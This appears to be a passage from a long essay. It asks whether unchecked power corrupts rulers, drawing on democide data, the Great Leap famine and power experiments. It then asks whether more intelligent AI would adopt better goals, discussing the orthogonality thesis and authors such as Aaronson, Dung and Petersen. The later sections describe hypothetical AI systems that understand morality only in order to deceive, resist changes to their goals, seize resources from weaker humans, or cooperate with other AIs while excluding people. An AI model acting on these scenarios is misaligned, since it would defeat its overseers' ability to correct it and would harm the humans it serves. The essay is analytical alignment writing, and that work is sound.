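A regime's power did not predict how many foreigners it killed. Almost all the people killed by democracies were foreigners in wartime, such as the civilians who died when Britain and the United States bombed German and Japanese cities. The same governments were far more careful with the lives of their own voters. Rummel's explanation is that wartime secrecy lets parts of a democratic government use power without being accountable for it. The British government, for example, told Parliament that it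 was attacking military targets when its policy was to bomb workers' homes. A simpler explanation is that foreigners can't vote a government out of office.

### How far to trust the totals

The political scientist Barbara Harff objects that Rummel nearly always chose numbers close to the highest guesses, and that his definition is so wide that it mixes different kinds of killing. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, compared Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia with demographic research and found them much too high, because they rested largely on hearsay and heavily biased writers. Rummel had assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out. Dulić disputes this. If a regime killed 100,000 people, an estimate can be at most 100,000 too low, but a hostile exile can easily guess a million too high.

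Errors like these don't necessarily change the ranking of regimes. In Rummel's data, the highest total for democracies was below the lowest for authoritarian regimes, and the highest for authoritarian regimes was below the lowest for totalitarian ones.

His later revision casts more doubt on that ranking. On the web page *20th Century Democide*, he raised the world total to 262 million, partly by adding 50 million deaths in colonies, where he had previously counted only 870,000. Several colonial powers were fairly democratic at home. His earlier figures imply that democracies killed about 2 million people, so if they caused even a fifth of the added deaths, their total would rise sixfold. That would support the idea that unchecked power is dangerous, since colonial subjects had little means of restraining their rulers, but it would count against the idea that democracies are run by gentler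 people.

### What narrower datasets show

Harff built a stricter list that covers only sustained campaigns to destroy a communal or political group. *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff, 2003) examines 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to such a campaign. The odds of a campaign were 3.5 times as high in autocracies as in full or partial democracies. They were about 2.5 times as high under leaders whose ideology justified persecuting or eliminating some category of people as under other leaders, though this estimate is less certain. A country in crisis had about a 3% chance of mass killing if it had none of Harff's six risk factors and about a 9% chance if autocracy was its only one, so most autocracies in serious trouble did not commit genocide.

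Whether regime type predicts mass killing depends heavily on which list of cases researchers use. Wayman and Tago (2010), in *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949-87*, ran the same kind of analysis on Rummel's list and on Harff's, and found that regime type generally predicted the start of killing in Rummel's cases but not in Harff's.

A newer dataset documents its coding decisions in more detail. In *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset*, Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020) identified 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017 in which an armed force killed at least 25 civilians in a year while targeting an ethnic, religious or political group. Their estimates show that electoral democracies had about 73% lower odds of starting such an episode than autocracies without meaningful elections. This difference is statistically significant, although they write that regime type is not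 significantly related to killing by governments. Autocracies that held unfair elections did no better than autocracies without meaningful elections. Countries with twice the income per head had about a third lower odds of starting an episode.

A successful coup roughly quadrupled the odds of mass killing. This fits *State-Sponsored Mass Murder*, which argues against Rummel that civil war and sudden political openings predict mass killing better than concentrated power does. A ruler who has just seized office, or who faces a rebellion, has a motive to kill his rivals' supporters. Some of the worst killing may therefore come from rulers who feel threatened rather than secure. Harff calls power "a permissive condition, not a root cause", and points out that Saudi Arabia is among the world's most authoritarian states but executes hundreds of people, not millions.

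*Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, 2006) compiled the longest record of mass killings, covering 163 episodes from 1820 to 1998. Richer and more democratic countries committed fewer mass killings in the twentieth century but more in the nineteenth, when the correlations were 0.33 for income and 0.42 for democracy. This was mostly because rich countries were conquering colonies, whose people lived outside the conquerors' political systems. Free societies also keep better records of their own crimes, which may exaggerate the nineteenth-century pattern.

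Non-state groups also kill civilians in large numbers. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted about 76,500 deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians in 2025, the most since 1994. The main reason for the rise was the massacres a paramilitary force carried out after capturing the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Governments killed almost 5,900 of the year's victims, according to Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*. The people of El Fasher were at the mercy of a militia, so the relevant question about any killers, government or not, is whether anyone could stop them.

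### The Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong faced no rebellion when he launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, so the famine that followed is a better test of what a secure ruler does. He meant the campaign to make China an industrial power within a few years. Officials moved peasants into communes and took many of them away from farming to dig irrigation works or smelt steel in backyard furnaces.

Estimates of deaths in the Great Leap Forward vary almost threefold. Monthly Review's *Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward?*, which is sympathetic to Mao, gives a figure of 16.5 million from official Chinese sources. *China's Great Famine* puts the toll at 36 million, or 5.5% of the population. The historian Frank Dikötter, quoted in Econlib (2011), estimates at least 45 million, including 2.5 million or more beaten or tortured to death.

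Mao wanted steel, national strength and rapid progress to communism. He had no evident wish to starve the peasants, who grew the food his plans depended on. But he was willing to risk their lives on a very large scale for those aims, and to keep doing so after the risk had become obvious.

Mao may not have known at first how bad things were. Local officials were afraid to admit failure, and China's government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes when the true figure was about 200 million. In 1959 the harvest fell to 170 million tonnes, yet the state took about 67 million, or 40%, up from 29% the year before. It also exported about 4.2 million tonnes, enough to feed 21 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each.

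Ignorance is a poor excuse for Mao's conduct after the summer of 1959. Reports of hunger had reached Beijing by that spring, and Mao had called for more moderate targets. In July his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao had the letter circulated, dismissed Peng and began a purge of people who shared Peng's doubts. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* describes officials returning to their provinces in an atmosphere of terror and continuing Mao's policies, and most of the deaths came after that.

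Simple measures, such as lower grain quotas, open granaries and an end to food exports, would have saved many of the victims. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) found that the countryside kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine. Death rates were higher where farmers produced more food per head, because the state took more grain from those regions and did not adjust its demands when harvests failed. But anyone who proposed such measures was contradicting Mao, and after Peng's dismissal everyone knew they could lose their post for it.

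The economist Amartya Sen argues that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because newspapers report hunger and voters punish governments that ignore it. India has not had one since independence. But Sen and Jean Drèze also calculated that, because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, more extra people died in India every eight years or so than had died in China's famine. Elections and newspapers seem to protect people much better from sudden disasters than from chronic neglect, and an unchecked government can sometimes do more about the neglect.

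The Great Leap famine also shows how much these counts depend on definitions. Rummel at first left it out of his total, but two books, one of them a biography of Mao, changed his mind, as he explained in a letter printed by Marginal Revolution (2005). Harff's list still omits it because her definition requires an intention to destroy a group. That is a serious omission for anyone asking whether someone with grand aims can be trusted with power, because indifference was enough to kill tens of millions of people.

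### Experiments on power

Psychologists can study power only on a small scale, but unlike historians, they can assign it at random. The simplest experiment is the dictator game, in which one person divides some money with a stranger who has no say. Christoph Engel's *Dictator games* (2011), an analysis of more than a hundred experiments, found that people gave away about 28% on average and that just over a third gave nothing. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the offer, leaving both players with nothing, and average offers rise to about 40%. So people offer more on average when their power is checked, though most share something even when it isn't.

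The psychologist Dacher Keltner has argued since the early 2000s that power makes people act more on impulse and pay less attention to others. In an experiment he ran with Geoff Ward, groups of three students discussed social issues, with one student chosen at random to judge the others' work. When a plate of five cookies arrived, the judges were more likely than the others to take a second one and to chew with their mouths open. The result is famous, but Keltner's 2003 review cited it as an unpublished manuscript.

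Keltner also co-wrote *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff and colleagues, 2012). In one of its seven studies, observers watched 274 vehicles at a Californian junction. About 30% of drivers in the most expensive class of car cut in front of others, compared with under 10% in the cheapest. But when Minah Jung and colleagues repeated the paper's two traffic studies in 2023, they found no evidence that drivers of expensive cars behaved worse. Wealth is also only loosely related to power over others.

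Another well-known claim is that feeling powerful makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported this in 2006, after asking some students to recall a time when they had power over someone. *Many Labs 3* (2016) repeated one of these experiments with about 3,000 people and found essentially no effect. Results that depend on briefly recalling power deserve little confidence unless a large study has reproduced them.

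### Whether power corrupts or reveals

Those experiments mostly test whether power makes people worse on average. A rival view is that power frees people to act on values they already have. If power corrupts, both good and bad people should behave worse once they gain it, and probably get worse over time. If power instead reveals their existing values, the gap between them should widen once they gain it, and their earlier behavior when unobserved should predict how they use it.

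*Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, tested whether the effect of power depends on moral identity, which is how much a person's sense of who they are depends on traits such as fairness and compassion. In a survey of 173 working adults, those who felt powerful were more likely to admit cheating their employer if their moral identity was weak, and less likely if it was strong. In an experiment, 102 students wrote about either a time when they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more improved their own chance of a prize but risked emptying the pool for everyone.

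| | Weak moral identity | Strong moral identity |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about an ordinary day | about 6.5 points | about 6.5 points |
| Wrote about having power | about 7.5 points | about 5.5 points |

Thinking about power barely changed the average but produced a two-point gap, as we would expect if power reveals character. But the experiment was small and used the same recall method that failed in *Many Labs 3*. No large direct replication appears to have been published.

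In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan and colleagues, 2015), leaders decided how much real money they and their followers would earn, and could earn more themselves by reducing the group's total. Among 478 participants, leaders with more followers, or with more options to choose from, took the selfish option more often. In a second study, which followed 240 participants over repeated rounds, people who had scored as more honest behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of having more power.

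These studies suggest that the values people hold before gaining power matter, but that power can still wear them down. That second possibility is more worrying for anyone hoping to select trustworthy rulers in advance, because a character test given before they have power would miss the later change.

A third possibility, suggested by historical evidence, is that power attracts or selects certain people. *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim, 2016) argues that leaders who came to power through revolution are more willing to commit mass killing, because they are more committed to transforming society and more inclined to see violence as effective. Mao had held such views for decades before 1958, so his record is only weak evidence that office corrupted him. It is good evidence that powerful people can be dangerous even when they sincerely want to improve the world.

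### Rulers who held back

Some powerful people and governments have accepted limits. George Washington gave up command of a victorious army in 1783 and left the presidency after two terms. South Africa's government built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them around 1990. Britain gave up a profitable slave trade and spent decades suppressing other countries' slave trades.

Most of these cases also have less flattering explanations. Washington would have had to fight other Americans to become a king. South Africa's white rulers were preparing to hand power to a Black majority and may not have wanted to hand over their nuclear weapons too. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons, but it had only around ten bombs in 1946, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Western Europe.

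Mikhail Gorbachev is a stronger example, because his predecessors faced similar choices. Soviet leaders sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. When communist governments across Eastern Europe were collapsing in 1989, Gorbachev had several hundred thousand soldiers in East Germany and kept them in their barracks. Soviet troops did kill more than a dozen people in Lithuania in January 1991. Gorbachev's incentives also differed from his predecessors', because the Soviet economy was failing and he wanted Western help. But several of his colleagues faced the same incentives and would have used much more force, as some of them showed by attempting a coup in August 1991, so his restraint came at least partly from his values.

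### Capability with and without checks

Many colonial powers and twentieth-century dictatorships used their wealth and capability to kill on a scale no medieval king could have managed. Their record fits poorly with the argument's third claim, that growing wealth and capability improved what people value.

*Military capacity and state perpetrated killings during internal conflicts* comes closest to separating a government's capability from the checks on it. It covers 60 governments that fought rebels between 1990 and 2011, and finds that a stronger military leads to more killing of civilians when the government would face few political consequences for it.

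The societies in which violence fell and the moral circle widened mostly spread their new capability across millions of people, who could sue, strike, vote, publish or leave. Their record supports a narrower version of the third claim, that getting richer tends to improve conduct, and sometimes values, among people who can check one another. Rulers without such checks have behaved much worse on average, but their conduct has also varied far more, partly because they held different values beforehand. Even the worst of them depended on soldiers and officials, and eventually died, so history has no example of completely unchecked power.

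## Whether greater intelligence brings better goals

Unchecked power would be less worrying if the intelligence used to gain it also gave its holder better goals. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues for such a link in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). He thinks education has improved what people want as well as their ability to get it, and he credits it with widening our empathy and leading to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

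Aaronson accepts that there are exceptions. He writes that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist behind a black market in nuclear technology, had never learned how to build a bomb. But he argues that if intelligence had no practical bearing on goals, nobody could regard education as a means of moral improvement. It would help people whose goals were already good and make everyone else more dangerous. Aaronson does regard education as morally improving, so he concludes that intelligence and goals must be linked.

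This argument treats education and intelligence as much the same thing. But schools teach values directly, so they could make pupils kinder without making them cleverer. They can also make pupils crueller, as German schools did in the 1930s by teaching children to despise Jews. Abolition only partly supports Aaronson, because many educated Britons thought slavery was wrong long before anyone organised a campaign against it.

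Sumner also thinks ethics improve with intelligence. He defended his low estimate of the danger from AI in Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025), a podcast debate that included a discussion of the Nazis as an outlier in history. He claims that an unaligned AI would probably have better ethics than an aligned one. For example, if Nazis built an AI and failed to give it their values, he expects that it would have more sympathy for Jews than an AI that shared those values.

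That is plausible, but mainly because Nazi values were so bad that almost any departure from them would be an improvement. Suppose we could score values from −10 to 10, and an unaligned AI was equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. Makers who scored −9 would get an AI with better values than their own 95% of the time, while makers who scored 5 would get one with worse values 75% of the time. Sumner's claim holds for fairly decent makers only if an AI's departures from their values tend to be improvements, which is what he and his critics disagree about.

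### Two readings of the orthogonality thesis

The usual objection to Aaronson and Sumner is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), defines intelligence here as the capacity to achieve goals, whatever they are, and a final goal as something an agent wants for its own sake. Money is not a final goal in this sense, because people want it for what it buys. The standard example of the thesis is an AI far cleverer than any human that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

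*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that people use the name "orthogonality thesis" for two different claims. The weaker claim is that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is logically and physically possible. The stronger one is that we should expect little or no relationship between the two. People confuse these claims partly because many take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Height and weight fit only the weaker kind of claim, since a tall person can be light but tall people are heavier on average.

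Human evidence can support the weaker claim but can't refute it. One brilliant person with monstrous goals shows that the combination is possible, and kind geniuses, however many, can't rule it out. The stronger claim is about how often intelligence and good goals go together, so a comparison of many people could count for or against it, at least for humans. But these people would all belong to one social species. Bostrom allowed that members of such a species might have motives related to cooperation, but argued that an artificial mind need not have any of them.

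Machines provide some evidence for the weaker claim. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any human, has no moral abilities. One participant in *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether goodness is a natural category, used to treat such systems as strong evidence that strategic ability can exist without moral ability. The participant now thinks the best language models understand what it means to be good.

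Aaronson compares the paperclip-maximising AI to people with IQs of 180 who have mastered philosophy and science but now care mostly about heroin. He thinks such cases are possible but unusual, because separating intelligence from good goals normally takes some effort. He calls his position the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" because he thinks the angle between intelligence and goodness is somewhat smaller than the 90 degrees at which orthogonal lines meet.

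He doesn't say how large the angle is, but it can be treated as a measure of correlation, because in statistics the correlation between two quantities is the cosine of the angle between them. The table below shows how likely an agent is to have worse values than average if its intelligence is three standard deviations above average, which is higher than about 99.9% of people. It assumes that intelligence and goodness both follow a bell curve.

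| Angle | Correlation | Chance of worse values than average |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 50% |
| 80° | 0.17 | 30% |
| 60° | 0.5 | 4% |

Suppose the angle between intelligence and goodness is 80 degrees, where 90 would mean no correlation. Aaronson would be right that the two are linked, but giving a single agent great power would still be a terrible risk. He therefore has to show that the correlation is strong and that it holds for minds very unlike the ones we have measured.

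### The Second World War as a test

Aaronson's main evidence for a strong link between intelligence and morality is the Second World War, which he calls a "civilization-scale test" of the orthogonality thesis. He describes most Nazi academics as second-raters who resented better colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert. The Allies had scientists and mathematicians such as Leo Szilard, John von Neumann, Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing. In his view, the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer people.

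Many of those people had little choice. In 1933 a new law removed most Jewish professors from German universities, and Hans Bethe lost his post at Tübingen because his mother came from a Jewish family. Lise Meitner escaped from Berlin in 1938. She later refused to work on the atomic bomb, though Aaronson names her among the scientists who armed the Allies or broke enemy codes. Fermi joined Italy's Fascist party in 1929 but emigrated in 1938 after racial laws put his Jewish wife at risk.

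Opposing a government that is persecuting you or your family takes no special moral insight. The Nazis lost so many scientists because the groups they persecuted included many scientists and their relatives. They also murdered Roma in huge numbers, which did almost no harm to German physics. They might have kept nearly all of their scientists if they had treated only other groups just as badly.

The scientists who could have stayed safely are a better test, and few of them left in protest, although the physicist Erwin Schrödinger did. This counts against a claim Dung repeats in presenting Aaronson's argument, that most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. Planck stayed and led Germany's main research organisation until 1937. Werner Heisenberg, whom Aaronson treats as one of only a few exceptions among first-rate scientists, worked on the German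 nuclear programme.

There were more exceptions than Aaronson suggests. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, publicly endorsed Hitler in 1924, nine years before he took power. Oswald Teichmüller, one of the most gifted mathematicians of his generation, organised a boycott of a Jewish professor's lectures. Nearly half of German doctors joined the Nazi party, compared with about a tenth of the population. Eight of the fifteen men who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates.

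These names and numbers don't show that intelligence made people more likely to support Hitler. Doctors had careers to protect, and a doctorate doesn't prove that someone is brilliant. A fair test would compare support for the Nazis among non-Jewish scientists with support among other non-Jewish Germans of the same age and class, instead of listing famous people on either side.

The outcome of the war is even weaker evidence that greater intelligence brings better goals. The winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union, and most German soldiers killed in the war died fighting it. The Allies also had far more factories and oil. In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 military aircraft and Germany about 40,000. The atomic bomb, the refugee physicists' most famous project, was ready only after Germany had surrendered. Scientific talent did matter, since codebreaking and radar helped defeat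 Germany, but Germany had plenty of talent too. Wernher von Braun's engineers built the first long-range ballistic missile, and thousands of concentration-camp prisoners died producing it.

Aaronson is right that a state can lose people it needs by persecuting people. But this gives a state a reason to behave well only if talented people can leave and it can't manage without them. An AI that could do its own science would not need to attract physicists, so it would not have this reason to behave well.

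### Understanding without concern

Aaronson finds it hard to believe that an AI could master moral philosophy, if only to deceive us better, without ever using it to question its own goals. Yet people often understand a moral argument without acting on it. Thomas Jefferson was among the most learned men of his time and wrote that slavery was wrong, but he enslaved more than 600 people over his life. He freed two while he was alive and five more in his will. Freeing the rest would have cost him most of his wealth, and he doesn't seem to have lacked any argument or fact that would have led him to do it.

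Psychopaths are a more extreme case, because they show very little empathy or remorse even though many of them can accurately describe what other people consider wrong. If they understand morality without caring about it, that counts against the idea that understanding produces concern. Sumner thinks instead that psychopaths can't empathise because something is missing from their cognition, in which case a more complete mind might not have the problem. But experts usually think psychopaths can empathise when someone tells them to or when it suits their purposes, and otherwise mostly don't.

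Psychopaths make up only about 1% of adults, so their existence supports the weaker reading of the orthogonality thesis much more than the stronger one. Most people who understand that something hurts others care at least a little. It is unclear whether understanding makes them care, or whether humans evolved to care and need understanding only to recognize when to care.

Language models make it easier to separate intelligence from goals. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Aaronson called the chatbots of the time improvisers that would play any role. Filan had asked one to write a speech for a New Zealand defence minister who was secretly an Australian spy, and it produced subtle advice that would have helped an Australian invasion. Aaronson said the chatbot had no actual desire to help Australia. By the same reasoning, a model that writes a moving defence of human rights may not have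 the goal of protecting them.

### Why an agent might keep a bad goal

Dung defends the orthogonality thesis while granting that a superintelligent AI might know exactly which goals are morally right and be able to change its own. Dung argues that the AI would usually have no reason to change them. If its only final goal is G, it judges every option, including giving up G, by how much G the option will produce. Giving up G will probably produce less of it, so the AI would judge the change to be a mistake.

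Dung compares this to a footballer whose goal is for his team to win. If he came to want the other team to win, he might change sides, and his current team would be more likely to lose. He therefore has a reason not to let his goal change, however good the arguments for the other team are.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that even humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable, so a superintelligence should be able to do so too. Dung can accept that it would have this ability, because his argument is about whether it would have a motive to use it. But people's final goals do change, and seldom because they calculated that the change would serve their old goals. For example, a man who never wanted children may find that he would die for his daughter. So Dung's argument shows that a clever agent would have no instrumental reason to adopt better goals, but leaves open whether its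 goals might change in some other way. He describes most of his argument as a defence against objections rather than a positive case for the thesis.

It also works best for an agent with one fixed goal. Aaronson doubts that powerful AI systems will have just one, since most people don't. An agent with several goals can use one to criticise another. For example, a businessman who values both profit and honesty may give up a profitable fraud because it is dishonest. This makes moral improvement possible, but he may instead give up his honesty for profit.

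### Petersen's argument from learned goals

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen gives the most detailed account of how intelligence might lead an AI to ethics. He starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because the AI has turned all the paper into clips. Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn the details of its goal.

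Petersen proposes that an agent can learn better final goals by using coherence as its standard, meaning how well all of its beliefs and goals fit together. The proposal responds to a problem that Petersen traces to David Hume. To learn that one final goal is better than another, an agent needs a standard. If the standard is a further goal, that was the real final goal all along, and without a standard the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. Coherence is meant to avoid both problems because it is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

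Petersen then argues that a coherent agent must take its future selves' goals into account. His example is Hortense, who cares about pain in the normal way except that she never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she must hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Because her present goals conflict with her future ones, Petersen doubts that she even counts as a single agent.

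An AI can copy itself or move between machines, so it has no sharp boundary between its future self and a separate descendant. Petersen concludes that it would treat its descendants' goals much like its own. He argues that the same should apply to its predecessors, so the AI would also look to the intentions of its designers, who would want paperclips that people can use. The designers' goals are connected to those of other humans. Petersen thinks an AI that tried to fit all of these goals together would be doing something very close to ethical reasoning.

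The step back to the designers is the weakest one. An agent can know what it was made for without sharing that purpose. People understand that natural selection shaped sexual desire because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. An AI could likewise learn what its designers wanted and treat this as a fact about them that gives it no special reason to change its own goals.

Believing that the boundaries between persons are blurry doesn't guarantee kindness either. Petersen discusses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering in the world as possible. He could accept that there is no deep difference between himself and his victims, and conclude only that his own suffering would be welcome too.

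Petersen also admits that his argument fails if a superintelligence could have a goal simple enough to write down in full, such as making copies of one exactly specified piece of wire. He puts the chance that superintelligent AI would automatically be ethical at about 30%. That is too low to rely on intelligence alone, but it doesn't imply a 70% chance of disaster, because developers might still succeed in deliberately giving an AI good goals.

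### What moral realism would add

Many people expect intelligence to improve goals because they believe there are moral facts to discover. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, a superintelligent AI might discover that cruelty is wrong much as it would discover a theorem. Aaronson says he is enough of a moral realist to think that an AI whose goals included pursuing wisdom would not kill us for the iron in our blood.

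Discovering moral truths may be harder than it sounds. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but using careful reasoning to remove the contradictions from two moral systems may not show which is true, because both can be consistent and still disagree about almost everything.

More philosophical reasoning might even make an AI less aligned with us, by weakening the values we would want it to keep. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad consider arguments that our moral beliefs are suspect because evolution favoured them for helping our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true. These arguments imply that we should change our values drastically, and Dale and Saad suggest that an AI that accepted them might change its own values just as drastically.

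Moral realism also doesn't settle whether knowing a moral fact would make an AI act on it. To show that it would, Aaronson would need something like internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to do it. Dung rejects the combination of realism and internalism as an objection to the orthogonality thesis. One difficulty is that internalism implies only some motivation, which a stronger desire could outweigh, as Jefferson's presumably did. An AI might also never make moral judgments in the internalist's sense. It could perfectly predict what a wise person would call wrong, which is all it needs to deceive people, and have no motivation to avoid doing it.

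Dung notes that even a perfectly moral superintelligence might make humanity extinct if that were the morally best thing to do. He adds that humans arguably should not resist in that case, but few people who hope for ethical AI have this outcome in mind.

### Cooperation that may leave humans out

In *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a reply to Sumner, Peter McCluskey largely grants that capable agents learn to cooperate. He suggests that this trend began well before humans, when single cells joined to form the first multicellular organisms. Among people, income and life expectancy provide a fairly objective measure of its benefits. He is therefore very confident that the dominant agents of the future will cooperate with one another, but much less sure that they will include humans.

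The cells in a body, for example, cooperate extraordinarily well, and one result is an immune system that kills bacteria by the million. Better cooperation within the group did not help the cells outside it, and in this case it put them in more danger.

McCluskey suggests looking at cats and chickens to see how beings with very different minds might get on. People are far cleverer than both, but they let cats sleep on their beds and keep chickens in sheds by the thousand. They treat the two differently because chickens are cheap food and most people enjoy the company of cats, and how well people understand either animal has little to do with it.

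Aaronson draws encouragement from cases that mostly involve people extending concern to other people, who could argue for themselves, refuse to work or rebel. Humans might have no such leverage over a superintelligent AI. McCluskey expects humans' place in its moral circle to depend on things that are hard to predict, such as how much effort it takes an AI to deal with humans and whether it has altruistic goals that cover them.

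## Whether the causes of human improvement would act on AI

An AI might behave well as it gained power even if intelligence alone did not improve its goals. Law, trade, protest, social pressure, security and schooling have improved how people treat one another, and some have also changed what people value. The human record is good evidence about AI only if some of these causes would act on a trained system and keep acting once it was much more powerful than the people around it.

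### Causes that need rough equality

Law restrains people because the state is stronger than any individual. Developers have a similar advantage over an AI system that they can retrain or switch off, but the advantage shrinks as the system gets better at evading them. Several AI systems might police one another instead. Yudkowsky expects that such systems could make deals with one another, but that humans would be too weak to bargain for inclusion. Carlsmith thinks some details of this argument are debatable but shares the general worry.

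Trade has a similar weakness. Suppose a farmer's work is worth $10 a day to an AI, and the farmer's land would be worth $1,000 a day to it as a solar farm. The AI can profit from trading with the farmer even though the farmer is much weaker, but it would gain a hundred times as much by taking the land. Trade therefore protects the farmer only while something else stops the AI from taking the land.

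One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that we don't usually fear newcomers just because their values differ from ours. Few people would rather live in a world of 800 million people than one of 8 billion, even though each person would have a larger share of power. The reader was also untroubled by the idea of 8 billion humans living beside 72 billion AI systems of roughly human ability, provided that the AIs weren't warlike and didn't unite against humans. That seems reasonable if the AI systems need customers, allies and courts as much as people do, but it doesn't reassure us about a system, or a coalition of systems, that needs none of these.

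Protest helps only those who can speak up and put pressure on others. Forethought points out that many future moral questions will concern beings who can't do this. Developers could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy a servitude that is still bad for them, and people who never exist can't protest. Humans could still complain to powerful AI systems, but a strike would achieve little against a system that didn't depend on human labor.

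Material security is the hardest cause to apply to AI, because in Inglehart and Welzel's theory it works through a childhood free from hunger. The nearest equivalent might be a goal that an AI can satisfy. Someone who has eaten enough stops competing for food, whereas an AI with a limitless goal can always use more resources. Carlsmith asks whether developers could make an AI's values level off in this way, as some people expect selfish human desires to do.

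Schooling and reasoning depend less on equal power. Developers control what an AI learns in far more detail than any school controls what its students learn, and the AI can retain what it learned after developers lose authority over it. An AI can also reason about its values without anyone forcing it to. Schooling and reasoning could therefore continue to shape the values of a very powerful AI, but it is less clear what those values would become.

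### Why past agreement may not continue

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would eventually discover what is good and want to pursue it. They give three explanations of why liberal values spread over the past few centuries. Under each explanation, the spread would not continue once AI systems can do nearly all human work, so the historical trend may not show that powerful people would come to pursue what is good.

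The spread of liberal values may have been a single event that could easily have turned out differently. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they might be much more authoritarian. Alternatively, liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, which needed people's labour. Or countries may have benefited from conforming to one another's values as the world globalised, because conformity made trade easier and war less likely.

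More than one of these explanations could be partly true, and none requires people to have become morally wiser. The timing of abolition probably depended on particular people and events, which gives some support to the first explanation. The other two depend on incentives that may not apply to an AI that doesn't need human workers or trading partners.

Present agreement may also be shallower than it looks. People with very different moral theories all value health, wealth and freedom, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. For example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. With far better technology, the first might want to turn people into beings in constant bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would consider a terrible loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many such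 disagreements to appear once the improvements everyone wants have been made and people can pursue their exact ideals.

Moral reflection has been compared to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres can't end up more than 20 metres apart, but if each walks 100 miles, they could end up 200 miles apart. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so its present moral agreement is weak evidence about where more reflection would lead.

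Advanced AI could greatly increase the amount of moral reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine each person running billions of simulations of themselves, each thinking for the equivalent of millions of years. AI advisers could also correct the factual and logical errors that cause much of today's moral disagreement. But people who start with different values and trust different ways of reflecting may still reach different conclusions without making a mistake. Likewise, if an AI starts with slightly strange values, careful reasoning could bring them closer to ours or take them much farther away.

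### Copying how people learn kindness

Some AI researchers are more interested in how each person comes to be kind than in the history of whole societies. Quintin Pope argues that evolution shaped a learning process, and that children get their values from that process and their own experience, not directly from evolution. Since the process fairly consistently produces kind adults, he argues, researchers could study it and copy the important parts without repeating evolution, just as the Wright brothers learned to fly by studying birds.

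Critics reply that kindness in humans arose under conditions an AI would not share. Human ancestors lived mostly among relatives, so helping a neighbour often helped someone with the same genes. They also dealt with the same people repeatedly, so cheats lost partners. The philosopher Brian Skyrms adds that cooperation can spread when people mostly meet others who behave as they do, and when they copy whoever is doing well.

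A small calculation shows why it matters whom people meet. Suppose half of a population cooperates and half cheats. When two cooperators meet, each gains 3, and when two cheats meet, each gains 1. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gains 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

| Who meets whom | Average gain from cooperating | Average gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets at random | 1.5 | 3.0 |
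| 90% of meetings are with the same type | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Cheating is the better strategy in the first case, and cooperation is better in the second. A powerful AI dealing with humans would have little reason to expect them to mirror its choices, and it might need to deal with them only once.

Pope can accept all of this, because it explains why evolution favoured a certain learning process. Engineers who understood that process could copy it without recreating the conditions that produced it. But those conditions may have shaped whom people learn to be kind to. Most people are much kinder to other people than to farmed animals, so an AI that learned kindness exactly as people do might reserve most of it for other AIs.

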